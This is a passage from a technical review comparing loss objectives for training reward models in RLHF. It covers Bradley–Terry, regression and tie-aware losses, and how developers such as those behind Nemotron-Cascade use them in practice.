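A clean test would train several reward models on the same labels and base model, changing only the loss, and then use each to train the same initial policy. It would also tune the KL penalty separately for each reward model, repeat the runs, and evaluate the policies with judges that weren't used in training. None of the available experiments does all of this. Sun and colleagues' best-of-500 simulation held the labels fixed but used small networks on frozen embeddings and no reinforcement learning. The studies of tie-aware DPO changed the loss but had no separate reward model, and Zhang and colleagues' joint training both changed the loss and added ratings.

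The largest differences between objectives come from studies that measured accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, regression beat plain BT by a large margin. This gap might carry over to the policies, but it may reflect poorly tuned BT training more than the objective itself. The PPO experiments suggest that the effect on the policies would shrink once both reward models worked reasonably well.

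### What developers report using

Reports published in 2025 and 2026 still mostly use Bradley–Terry for pairwise data. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026) includes it in the standard recipe. Malik and colleagues used it for about 120 reward models with 8 billion parameters and five with 70 billion. Meta's CharacterFlywheel, described in March 2026, uses a Bradley–Terry model that scores single responses to guide training.

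In the December 2025 report on *Nemotron-Cascade*, reinforcement learning with such a reward model raised the Arena-Hard score of an 8-billion-parameter policy from 70.0 to 90.1. On LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test, the score rose from 56.7 to 67.2, although the training prompts excluded mathematics and competitive programming. But on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey exact instructions such as word limits, the score fell from 70.8 to 50.1. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a conflict between satisfying human preferences and following instructions exactly. They then trained the model on rule-based checks, and the finished model scored 90.2 on IFEval.

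That project also had to work around the open-ended scale of BT scores. The developers wanted to penalise responses that mixed languages, but no fixed number would reliably be a low reward, so they gave each such response the lowest score in the batch minus 10. They also divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so one penalised response shrinks the differences among the others. If seven responses score from −3 to 3 in steps of 1 and an eighth gets −13, the normalised gap between neighbouring scores falls from 0.50 to 0.21.

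Developers also use other objectives. Meta trains its classifiers for CharacterFlywheel on single responses, and recent video reward models use the Rao–Kupper loss to handle ties. Among slightly older systems, Llama 2 used margin BT, and Afsharrad and colleagues credit Gunter and colleagues (2024) with treating preference grades as probabilities. Some developers use a language model as the judge instead of training a separate scoring layer. Such judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 (both current in mid-2025), have five of the ten highest scores that Malik and colleagues list for RewardBench 2. For mathematics and code, developers often skip the reward model and check answers with rules or by running programs, as Wang, Lee and colleagues do in the later stages of their training.

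The popularity of Bradley–Terry (BT) is weak evidence that reward models need it, because developers rarely report having tried anything else. Wang, Lee and colleagues compared model sizes, base models and an extra stage of preference training, all with the BT loss. Malik and colleagues varied the base model, data, learning rate and number of passes. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did compare objectives. They recommend BT for reinforcement learning, with regression a close second, but they base this ranking on RewardBench accuracy.

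Convenience could explain the pattern just as well. Public datasets often come as chosen and rejected responses, existing software supports the Bradley–Terry (BT) loss, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents it as the canonical implementation. Developers who start with these have little reason to change the loss when better data or a larger model offers a more predictable gain. Successful projects such as *Nemotron-Cascade* show that BT training is good enough to produce strong policies, but most developers would probably still use it even if several other objectives worked equally well.
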